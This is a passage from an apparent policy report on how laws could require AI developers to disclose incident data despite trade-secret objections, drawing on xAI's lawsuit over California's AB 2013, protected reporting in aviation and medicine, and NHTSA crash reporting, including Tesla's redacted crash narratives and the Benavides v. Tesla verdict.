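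xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The next day it published a general summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without suing, which weakens the claim that compliance must reveal valuable secrets, as Sokhansanj points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026).

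On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasons. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified any particular secret that the law would expose. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter commercially, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

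xAI came closer with its argument that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that this argument would succeed, but that was not enough to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate than other speech. California still has to show that the law is no broader than necessary, and the evidence on that was incomplete. A disclosure law can therefore survive a takings claim and still fail on free-speech grounds.

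xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of its case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

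### Would the same reasoning protect logs?

A law requiring developers to publish how often their agents caused harm would resemble AB 2013 because it would require general information, and a developer would struggle to name a secret that the figure revealed. A law requiring them to publish full transcripts, classifier flags and the steps of an investigation would be easier to challenge, because the developer could identify a specific detection rule that the records revealed. Outside investigators need these records most, so the most useful disclosure laws face the strongest takings claims.

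The public interest in incident data may offset this. Koh writes that companies' expectations of confidentiality may be especially weak for health and safety information, which governments have long required them to disclose. Hattingh (2026) concedes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that the public's need for summaries of training data may seem less immediate than its need for lists of food ingredients. A state could more easily explain why people need to know how an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers than why they need those summaries.

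If a law covers logs made before it took effect, a developer cannot avoid disclosing them by leaving the market now, so the state cannot easily present disclosure as a condition that the developer accepted. Hattingh makes the same point about AB 2013's coverage of models released since 2022. A law limited to later incidents would be safer from challenge, but it would exclude records of the failures that prompted legislators to pass it.

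A coding agent's log can also contain a customer's secrets, such as a bank's payment code. The bank could have a stronger takings claim than the developer, because the state could argue that the developer accepted disclosure as a condition of selling AI models, while the bank only bought one. Removing the bank's code before publication would reduce the problem, though investigators might need the code to understand what the agent did.

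### Redactions in published safety frameworks

The state laws on frontier AI let large developers redact trade secrets from the safety frameworks they must publish. California's SB 53 also allows redactions needed to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

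Hattingh criticised earlier drafts of the California, New York, Illinois and Michigan bills for two reasons. First, a developer could redact its whole method for testing a dangerous ability, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was sound. Second, if states always accept that commercial secrecy outweighs public safety, developers may come to expect this, and a court may treat the expectation as reasonable. An exemption meant to avoid takings claims could then strengthen such claims against later laws that require more disclosure.

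The enacted laws only partly answer this criticism. California did not adopt a public-interest exception and has no special procedure for challenging a redaction. But redactions must be necessary, so the Attorney General could argue that a developer that redacted too much had failed to publish a compliant framework. Illinois will require audits, and the auditors could also check redactions. But when the audit requirement was still a draft, Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle trade secret disputes.

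His concern about later takings claims is plausible, especially after *Philip Morris*, but *Monsanto* limits it. Letting developers redact this year's framework does not promise that they can redact next year's. If California announced that developers could no longer redact their test methods from future frameworks, it would be changing the terms in advance, as Congress did in 1978, and developers would know the new terms before they published. A takings claim would be stronger if the state demanded text that developers had already redacted and stored under the five-year rule.

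Confidential incident reports more closely resemble the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978. If California later published them, a developer could argue that the state had broken a promise of secrecy. The developer would still need a trade secret to protect, and the brief description the law requires may not contain one. More detailed reports would be more useful to officials, but developers could claim more of their contents as trade secrets.

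### Which disclosure rules could survive?

Legislators have several ways to reduce the risk of a successful takings claim.

| Design | Who could see the secret | Why it may survive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise of secrecy | Officials, and possibly the public later | The developer has no assurance to rely on | A court may infer an expectation anyway, as in *Philip Morris* |
| Disclosure to government only | Officials | The information remains secret from competitors | Outsiders cannot check the developer or the regulator |
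| Disclosure as a condition of a benefit | Whoever the law specifies | The developer can refuse the benefit | The condition may itself be unconstitutional |
| Compensation by arbitration | The public | The developer can be paid for its loss | Secrets are hard to value, and somebody has to pay |
| Public-interest exception | The public, in selected cases | The developer knows about the exception in advance | Officials may never use it |

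**Disclosure to government only** prevents public scrutiny but probably still gives a regulator most of what it needs. It could still lead to a dispute over how the government uses the data. *Monsanto* also concerned the EPA's use of one company's data to evaluate competitors' products. Suppose a developer confidentially reports how it detected an attack on a bank, and the regulator passes the technique to nine other developers. The technique is still secret from the public, but the developer has lost its advantage over its main competitors. A law could avoid such a dispute by stating from the start that officials may use reports to issue safety warnings.

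**Compensation** spares the state from guessing in advance which disclosures are takings. Musser recommends it because, in *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent pesticide companies to arbitration before they could go to court. Massachusetts had no compensation procedure, so a court struck down its whole law. Under the pesticide system, a competitor that relied on another company's data had to offer to pay for them. Finding someone to pay for an AI incident log would be harder, since the main beneficiaries might be thousands of organisations that avoided an attack. The state would probably have to pay, and might publish less as a result.

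**A public-interest exception** can survive in court without producing much disclosure. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, and the industry put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. At the time of the 2025 ruling, Oregon had never published any of the claimed secrets, and its lawyer acknowledged that the lawsuit might have influenced this. For AI, Hattingh proposes an exception for information needed to inform the public about catastrophic risks, and would have the Attorney General review each redaction and hear the developer's reply. Compulsory review would make the exception harder for officials to ignore, but they would need technical staff to carry it out.

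### Can a state make disclosure the price of doing business?

Pesticide companies gave up secrecy in exchange for permission to sell their products. A state might offer AI developers a similar exchange, but the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits what a government may demand in return for a benefit. Musser notes that some scholars argue a state violates this doctrine when it makes a company surrender its trade secrets to get a licence.

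The drug industry made a similar argument against Oregon, based on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). In *Horne*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not treat permission to sell 53% of a raisin crop as a benefit and require growers to give up the other 47% in exchange. An earlier decision had held that the right to build on one's own land was not a government benefit either. An AI developer could likewise argue that selling software is an ordinary right rather than a government benefit.

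Koh answered that selling drugs is more like selling pesticides than raisins. *Horne* itself distinguished a law that makes companies disclose the hazards of dangerous substances before selling them. An AI case could therefore depend on whether judges see a frontier model as a hazardous product or as ordinary software. Evidence that models can help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks would support treating them as hazardous.

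This argument works best when the government offers something a developer can realistically refuse. Hattingh describes a federal proposal that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published safety information and redacted trade secrets only where these were unrelated to safety. A developer could decline the protection and keep its secrets. A disclosure duty that covers models used only inside the company is harder to describe as a condition of selling them, and some of the most capable models are never released.

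Musser suggests other defences, including the government's power to take property without compensation in an emergency and states' greater freedom when protecting public health. Courts have not decided whether either would cover disclosure of an AI developer's safety tests.

### How the EU treats clinical trial data

European drug regulators give companies less control over redactions. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, the European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports that companies submit when seeking approval for a medicine. Companies may propose redactions to protect commercially confidential information, but the agency decides whether to accept them. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the release of a study report on a muscular dystrophy drug over the objections of its maker, PTC Therapeutics. The court expected the company to explain how releasing particular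 information would harm its commercial interests, and did not presume that the whole report was confidential.

Bernal also expected xAI to identify particular secrets, but in a lawsuit against an entire statute. The European agency can apply that standard to individual passages before publication. An AI regulator with the same power could publish an incident report and withhold only the few lines describing a detection rule. It would need the unredacted report to do so, but under SB 53 the unredacted version of a published framework stays with the developer.

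## Does protecting reporters bring in more incident data? Evidence from aviation and medicine

Aviation and medicine both use protected reporting, which limits how anyone may use a report against the person or firm that filed it. Regulators give up some chances to punish mistakes in the hope of learning about more of them. Protection seems to bring in more reports where people had been afraid to file them. There is much less evidence that the extra reports prevent harm.

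### How US aviation divides the rights

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, because it expected more reports if a third party kept reporters anonymous.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works. Anyone may file a report, including pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA sends back the strip of the form with the reporter's name, keeps no copy, and deletes details that could identify the other people involved. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use the reports in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with names attached.

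The FAA may still learn of a mistake from another source, such as radar, and find that a pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. The strip that NASA returns proves that the pilot filed in time. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a selfish reason to report it, even if nobody seems to have noticed.

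Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programmes use data from aircraft recorders instead of people's accounts. An airline downloads data from routine flights and looks for warning signs, such as approaching the runway too fast. It keeps the detailed data and gives the FAA only aggregates. Under a 2001 regulation, the FAA may not use the data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. If someone subpoenas safety information that a company submitted voluntarily and the FAA has designated as protected, the FAA consults the company and withholds the information unless both agree to release it or a court orders its release, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

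The third programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools data from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has run it since 2007. Airlines remove crew and company names before they send MITRE their recorder data and their employees' safety reports, and a board of government, airline, manufacturer and union representatives controls every use of the data. By January 2013 ASIAS had access to more than 136,000 employee reports and recorder data from over 9 million flights, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013).

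The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that ASIAS covered 99% of airline operations by September 2020, but the FAA's airline inspectors still generally could not see even national trends. Only about 70 FAA accounts had access to the confidential data. Among the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS and answered a survey, 74% said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight.

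### How medicine does it

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, which the federal government lists but does not run. The Act makes this material privileged, so patients who sue cannot normally obtain it or use it in court. A judge may admit it in a criminal case after reviewing it privately. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records.

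Reporting is mandatory for medical devices, and reporters get much less protection. A manufacturer that learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year and publishes most of them, without patients' names or trade secrets. A report is not an admission of fault. Private plaintiffs generally cannot use a hospital's report as evidence, but this exclusion does not cover manufacturers' reports.

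| Scheme | Who supplies the data | Who keeps the identifiable version | Main protection | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individuals | Nobody, after NASA processes the report | No enforcement use; penalties waived for some mistakes | De-identified reports |
| FOQA | Airlines | The airline | No enforcement use, except for criminal or deliberate acts | Very little |
| ASIAS | Airlines | The airline | A joint board controls access and use | Occasional findings |
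| Patient safety organisations | Hospitals and clinicians | The hospital and the safety organisation | Legal privilege | National totals |
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | The FDA and the firm that reported | Limited, and stronger for hospitals | Most reports |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine other industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because fear of a fine deters people who could make useful reports. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, and agencies without enforcement powers often run the voluntary ones.

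### Does protection increase reporting?

The clearest before-and-after case is Denmark, which in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity if they reported incidents promptly. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg recounts in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number of these incidents stayed the same, controllers had previously reported only about a third of them.

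Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so immunity alone may not explain the rise. The two measures probably reinforced each other, since immunity made reporting safe for controllers and the legal duty gave them a reason to do the paperwork.

US airlines run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. American and Delta withdrew for a time because of disputes over punishing pilots who had disclosed mistakes, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. These withdrawals suggest that employees and airlines care about the protection, but they don't show how many reports it produces.

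The growth of ASRS is weaker evidence than it looks that protecting reporters brings in more reports. The system received its millionth report in March 2012, after 36 years, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* states that the total has since passed two million. But the system's main protections are decades old, so the recent growth may be due more to online filing and heavier traffic.

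Protection can also fail to attract reporters. A US railway scheme copied ASRS, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the failure to a lack of industry support. The FAA, by contrast, had involved airlines and unions early in the design of its system.

### How much do reporters miss?

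Hospitals have the best estimates of under-reporting because researchers can compare incident reports with patients' charts. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the Inspector General of the US health department found that staff had reported only 14% of the harmful events that reviewers identified among Medicare patients. For 62% of all the events, staff had not thought the event was the kind they should report, so immunity would not have helped.

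David Classen and colleagues found an even larger gap in a 2011 study of three hospitals. Reviewers searched charts for clues that something had gone wrong, such as a drug used to reverse an overdose. They found 354 of the 393 harmful events identified in the study by any method, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four.

Reports and records therefore provide different information. A nurse can explain why two drugs were easy to confuse, which a chart may not show, but searching the charts gives a much better idea of how often it happens. AI developers have a similar choice between collecting staff reports and searching transcripts for signs of failure. A rule that encouraged staff to report failures but made the developer delete its logs could lose far more evidence than it gained.

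Wildlife collisions show that reporting can be much more complete. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Pilots have little to fear from reporting a bird strike, and at least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one. The damage is also often obvious, unlike many errors that hospital staff miss.

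### Do more reports mean fewer deaths?

The director of ASRS told NBAA that reports to the system had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and activity during critical parts of a flight. This is a plausible example of reports changing how crews work, but before the system existed, investigators had already blamed distracting conversation for a fatal crash in 1974. Aviation has become much safer since then for many other reasons, including more reliable engines, better training and collision warning systems. There was no second US air transport system without protected reporting to compare with over the same period, so nobody can calculate how many lives protected reporting saved.

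By late 2013, a joint government and industry team had identified 76 safety improvements since 2007, but only five resulted from ASIAS's confidential data, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. One of the five reduced the number of terrain warnings in cockpits. The count is a rough measure of ASIAS's contribution because it leaves out changes that individual airlines made after studying their own data, and five improvements could still be valuable. But it gives little support to the idea that pooling protected data has produced most of aviation's safety gains.

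Medical evidence is similar. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015), by Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey, reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change procedures but little evidence that patients did better. The health department's Inspector General reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80% of these said its feedback had helped prevent future events. This is weak evidence of an effect on patients, because the hospitals had chosen to join and were judging their own success.

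Some of the better evidence on outcomes comes from laws that require reporting without granting immunity. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study in which Kesari examined state laws that require companies to notify attorneys general of data breaches. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies improved their security to avoid having to report. Immunity would remove some of that incentive.

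Lawsuits can also produce useful safety data. Anaesthetists in the Closed Claims Project studied insurers' files on closed malpractice cases and used the results to improve practice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Better patient monitors spread in the same period, which makes the project's effect hard to isolate. But a rule that kept every injured patient's case out of court would have removed the project's source of data.

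### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, found that several reporting systems had contained warnings.

Pilots filed 85 protected reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near DCA in under five years, or about 18 a year (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Automated position data recorded about 390 encounters a month in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these encounters were probably routine, so the two figures don't measure the same danger, but the automated data covered far more flights and didn't depend on pilots choosing to file a report.

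Several organisations had part of the evidence. The airline could see some collision warnings from its own aircraft but not the wider position data, and the army did not participate in ASIAS. Helicopter operators were often unaware that they had triggered warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

The FAA had the most data but still missed the risk. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 events around the airport in three years, but reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near collision. Controllers filed about 40 protected reports a year and said they felt comfortable doing so, but managers rejected a proposal to move the helicopter route. Some other staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, even though a confidential form was available.

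In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, Bedford told senators that the problem was a failure to act on data, "not a lack of data". This is largely true of the FAA, but the army had no programme for collecting and analysing its helicopters' flight data. Homendy also concluded that limited access to existing data had made it harder for government and industry to identify the danger.

### Who pays for the protection?

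The public lacked full information about near misses. Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025) reports that lawmakers apparently did not know about the FAA's data on them when Congress added flights at Reagan National in 2024. The NTSB now wants a public database of close encounters. In October 2026, however, the FAA issued an order exempting information shared through a government and industry safety partnership from public records requests, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. The order covers risk assessments and records of whether recommended improvements were carried out, so outsiders may find it harder to check whether anyone fixed a known hazard. It does not cover crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.

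An injured patient may be unable to see the hospital's analysis of what went wrong. The family of Marie Charles, who suffered serious neurological injuries at a Florida hospital, sought its records of earlier incidents. The hospital argued that the Patient Safety Act protected some of them from disclosure. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family, partly because state law already required the hospital to create those records. Legislators could similarly protect an AI developer's voluntary analysis but not the logs and incident records that the law requires it to keep.

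Secrecy can also hide a repeated fault from other users. For years the FDA let some device makers file summaries of known problems in a database that the public could not search. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000. The manufacturers had reported the malfunctions, so more protection for reporters would not have shown surgeons the scale of the problem. The FDA ended the programme and published the old data in 2019.

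### Would it work for AI?

Airlines fly many of the same aircraft, so one airline's discovery can help another. AI has this advantage too, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. But a bank and a hospital may use the same model so differently that a report from one is little help to the other. And with so few developers, removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity.

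The NTSB can establish what happened without deciding whom to fine, and companies take part in its investigations partly to get access to the information. AI has no comparable independent investigator. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that public AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's investigators. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends creating an investigative safety board. The regulator in each of the three federal AI bills would not fill this role if it also punished the companies it investigated.

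Pilots have training, a licence to protect and unions that help run some of the reporting programmes. An engineer at an AI developer has the expertise but no licence, so gains nothing from a promise not to suspend one. The engineer is more likely to fear losing a job or exposing the company to a lawsuit. A useful scheme would have to limit how employers and courts, as well as regulators, could use a report. Ordinary users have less to lose, but they may not recognise a failure or know which company's model caused it.

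Aviation has not fully settled on a common way to describe events. MITRE had to reclassify airlines' inconsistent reports, and the NTSB found no standard definition of when aircraft are too close to each other. In medicine, the federal government publishes common forms for patient safety reports. AI has no agreed classification for incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a rising number of incidents could mean either that models have become more dangerous or that more people use them. Airlines can account for usage by dividing incidents by the number of flights. AI developers would need to disclose a comparable figure, such as the number of agent sessions.

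Competition may be a larger obstacle than any of these. Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would work for AI, because developers are reluctant to share technical details and too close a relationship with a regulator could weaken oversight. Flight-data programmes may be a better model. An AI agent, like an aircraft, can produce a record whether or not anyone wants to report a mistake. The developer or customer could keep the details while a third party analysed the trends. But the state laws on frontier AI don't require logs comparable to the flight recorders that airliners must carry by law.

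## What happens when crash data are a competitive asset? Evidence from self-driving cars

Companies that build driving software use data from the road to improve it, and US law requires them to report certain crashes. AI developers are in a similar position if they train on their users' conversations and must report critical safety incidents. Car companies have kept collecting data under this requirement, but some have resisted letting anyone else see it.

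### Who controls a car's data?

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and similar readings from the last seconds before a crash. The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes these data the property of the car's owner or, for a leased car, the lessee. Few other laws assign ownership of machine-generated data so clearly. Others may retrieve the data only with the owner's or lessee's consent, under a court order, for a federal safety investigation, to guide emergency medical care, or for research that does not identify the owner.

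The Act covers only a small part of what a modern car records. The federal definition of an event data recorder excludes audio and video, and the Act does not extend to the much larger logs that a connected car sends to its maker. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports, based on accounts from people who work with such data, that makers can choose remotely what their cars send back, such as examples of vehicles overtaking in tunnels. The owner therefore has a right to a few seconds of readings, while the maker controls the footage that could explain what the software detected. A pedestrian hit by the car has no property right in the readings or the footage.

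### What the standing order requires

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required named companies to report crashes under a standing order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if the driving software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Its rules are stricter for automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, than for "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road.

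| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Other property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
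| Lesser damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

Most of these triggers, such as an airbag deploying, are easy to observe. By contrast, an AI developer in California may have to decide whether a model's deception has materially increased a catastrophic risk. The deadline starts when the company receives notice from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, far above the fines in the New York and Illinois AI laws.

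Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions the software was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. The order expressly gives no assurance of secrecy for everything else, which should weaken any claim that publication takes a trade secret. NHTSA tells companies to mark only the specific information within the three items that qualifies, and it withholds properly marked information until its chief counsel rules on the request.

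The 2025 amendment removed the duty to report Level 2 crashes whose only trigger was a tow, added the $1,000 threshold, and gave companies five days instead of one to report severe crashes. Consumer Reports argued that the government should have strengthened the programme instead of scaling it back. The order has not changed since, and in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA said it would keep the current version and was planning a regulation to make it permanent. It rejected requests to collect mileage and near misses, which it said would add to companies' burden. Near misses are a large part of what aviation's protected reporting schemes collect. NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring.

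### What Tesla and Waymo disclose

*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and redacts the narrative in 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Reporters at Electrek, the news site that published the article, have been trying to identify the fatal crashes by matching the unredacted fields, such as city, month, time and speed, to local news. This can link a report to a named victim, but it cannot recover Tesla's account of what the software did.

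Tesla's large share of the reports does not show that its cars are more dangerous. Tesla drivers probably use driver assistance for more miles than any other company's customers, as Lambert acknowledges. Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

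Robotaxis give a more direct comparison. Waymo and the other operators published detailed crash narratives from the start, but Tesla redacted all of its own until May 2026, arguing that publication would harm it financially because competitors could use the data to judge its progress. It then released all 17 narratives it had filed, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes. In eight of the crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, often while it was stationary. In another eight, the Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle, twice while a remote human operator was driving. In the remaining crash, a dog ran into the Tesla's path.

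The narratives were better for Tesla than many critics had expected. In Grossman's model of voluntary disclosure, a seller with good news reveals it, because buyers assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. Tesla withheld the narratives for most of a year. It may have valued secrecy from competitors more than a better reputation, or it may have redacted every report so that releasing good ones would not set a precedent for releasing bad ones. In either case, buyers' suspicion was not enough to make it disclose promptly.

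Crash rates are harder to establish than the circumstances of single crashes, because NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size. In February, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported Electrek's estimate that Tesla had one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 reported crashes and about 800,000 paid miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* compares this with one crash per 98,000 miles for Waymo, over more than 127 million miles. It also cites Tesla's estimate that an average American driver has a minor crash every 229,000 miles.

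Fourteen crashes are too few for a firm comparison with Waymo. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, 14 in 800,000 miles is consistent with a true rate from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, a range that includes Waymo's figure. The mileage may also be too low, because paid miles may leave out empty trips and some of the crashes happened with no passengers aboard. But Tesla's cars had safety monitors who could have prevented some crashes, while Waymo's figure is for driverless cars. The comparison with human drivers is even weaker, because people rarely report a scraped kerb or a clipped mirror.

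In July 2026 Tesla reported a crash in Houston with a remote operator in control, the third of its kind. Electrek (2026) points out that Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how risky remote operation is. By November, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, had counted five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. It also counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September, well over twice as many as a year earlier, and calculated that crashes had risen faster than miles driven. Part of that increase may reflect a shift towards city driving, which is harder.

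### Why companies hold back safety data

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people in 2023, each from a different organisation working on self-driving cars. They included engineers, researchers and managers, and three had academic affiliations. The team recruited them through personal contacts because companies' secrecy made open recruitment difficult. People who agree to such interviews are probably more open than their colleagues, so the study may understate the industry's reluctance to share data.

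The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained that many companies' cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting "the same data over and over". They did not regard privacy as a serious obstacle, since companies already blur faces, and the researchers suggest that it may sometimes serve as an excuse. The main obstacle was that the data reveal how a company works:

- **What it considers dangerous.** One team searched for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision. A competitor that saw the selected clips could infer the search rule.
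- **How it builds its models.** The format and labels can reveal the design of sensors and software, including prototypes that the company has not released.
- **Where its software fails.** A collection of difficult cases is also a list of the system's weaknesses.
- **Who may be liable.** The records can show that a driver was looking at a phone, or that the company knew about a problem.

Finding and labelling these cases is also expensive. One interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label data. A law that made the company share its labelled data with competitors would weaken its incentive to pay for this work, as Demsetz's argument about copied ideas predicts. Requiring the company to report the basic facts of each crash would take much less from it, because it could keep its labels and search rules private.

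Sandhaus and colleagues propose a similar division. Companies would have to share knowledge that is essential to safety but could keep private the design insights that give them a competitive advantage. For example, they could add dangerous road situations to a common simulator without revealing how their own software handles them. The researchers also suggest public funding to help cover the cost of preparing the data.

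Some knowledge belongs in both categories. The rule about people lying on the ground gives the company that invented it an advantage, but it could also help another company discover a crash that its software had missed. A workable disclosure rule might require companies to publish what happened in a crash but not how they found the cause. The detailed narratives that Waymo and other operators file suggest that companies can describe a crash without revealing their methods for investigating it.

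### The crash record in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

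The car had sent a record of the crash, including video, to Tesla's servers within minutes. Benavides's family and Angulo sued and asked for the data, but Tesla repeatedly said it did not have them. A forensic expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's own computer and found evidence of the upload. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing key evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not believed the record was there, as the Associated Press reported at the time of the verdict.

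The record let experts reconstruct what the car's cameras and software had detected before the impact. The jury would otherwise have had to rely much more on McGee's memory and Tesla's account. The event recorder law did not help the victims, because neither of them owned the car. They obtained the evidence through a lawsuit and a technical specialist, which many injured people could not afford.

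The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about a system that only assisted them. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. Its lawyers said that he had accepted responsibility "from day one", as quoted in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*.

In August 2025 the jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury also heard evidence about Tesla's marketing, so nobody can know whether it would have reached the same verdict without the recovered data. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

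Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages are unjustified because the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. If the court reverses the punitive award, Tesla would owe less than a fifth of the original sum.

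### Did mandatory reporting reduce collection?

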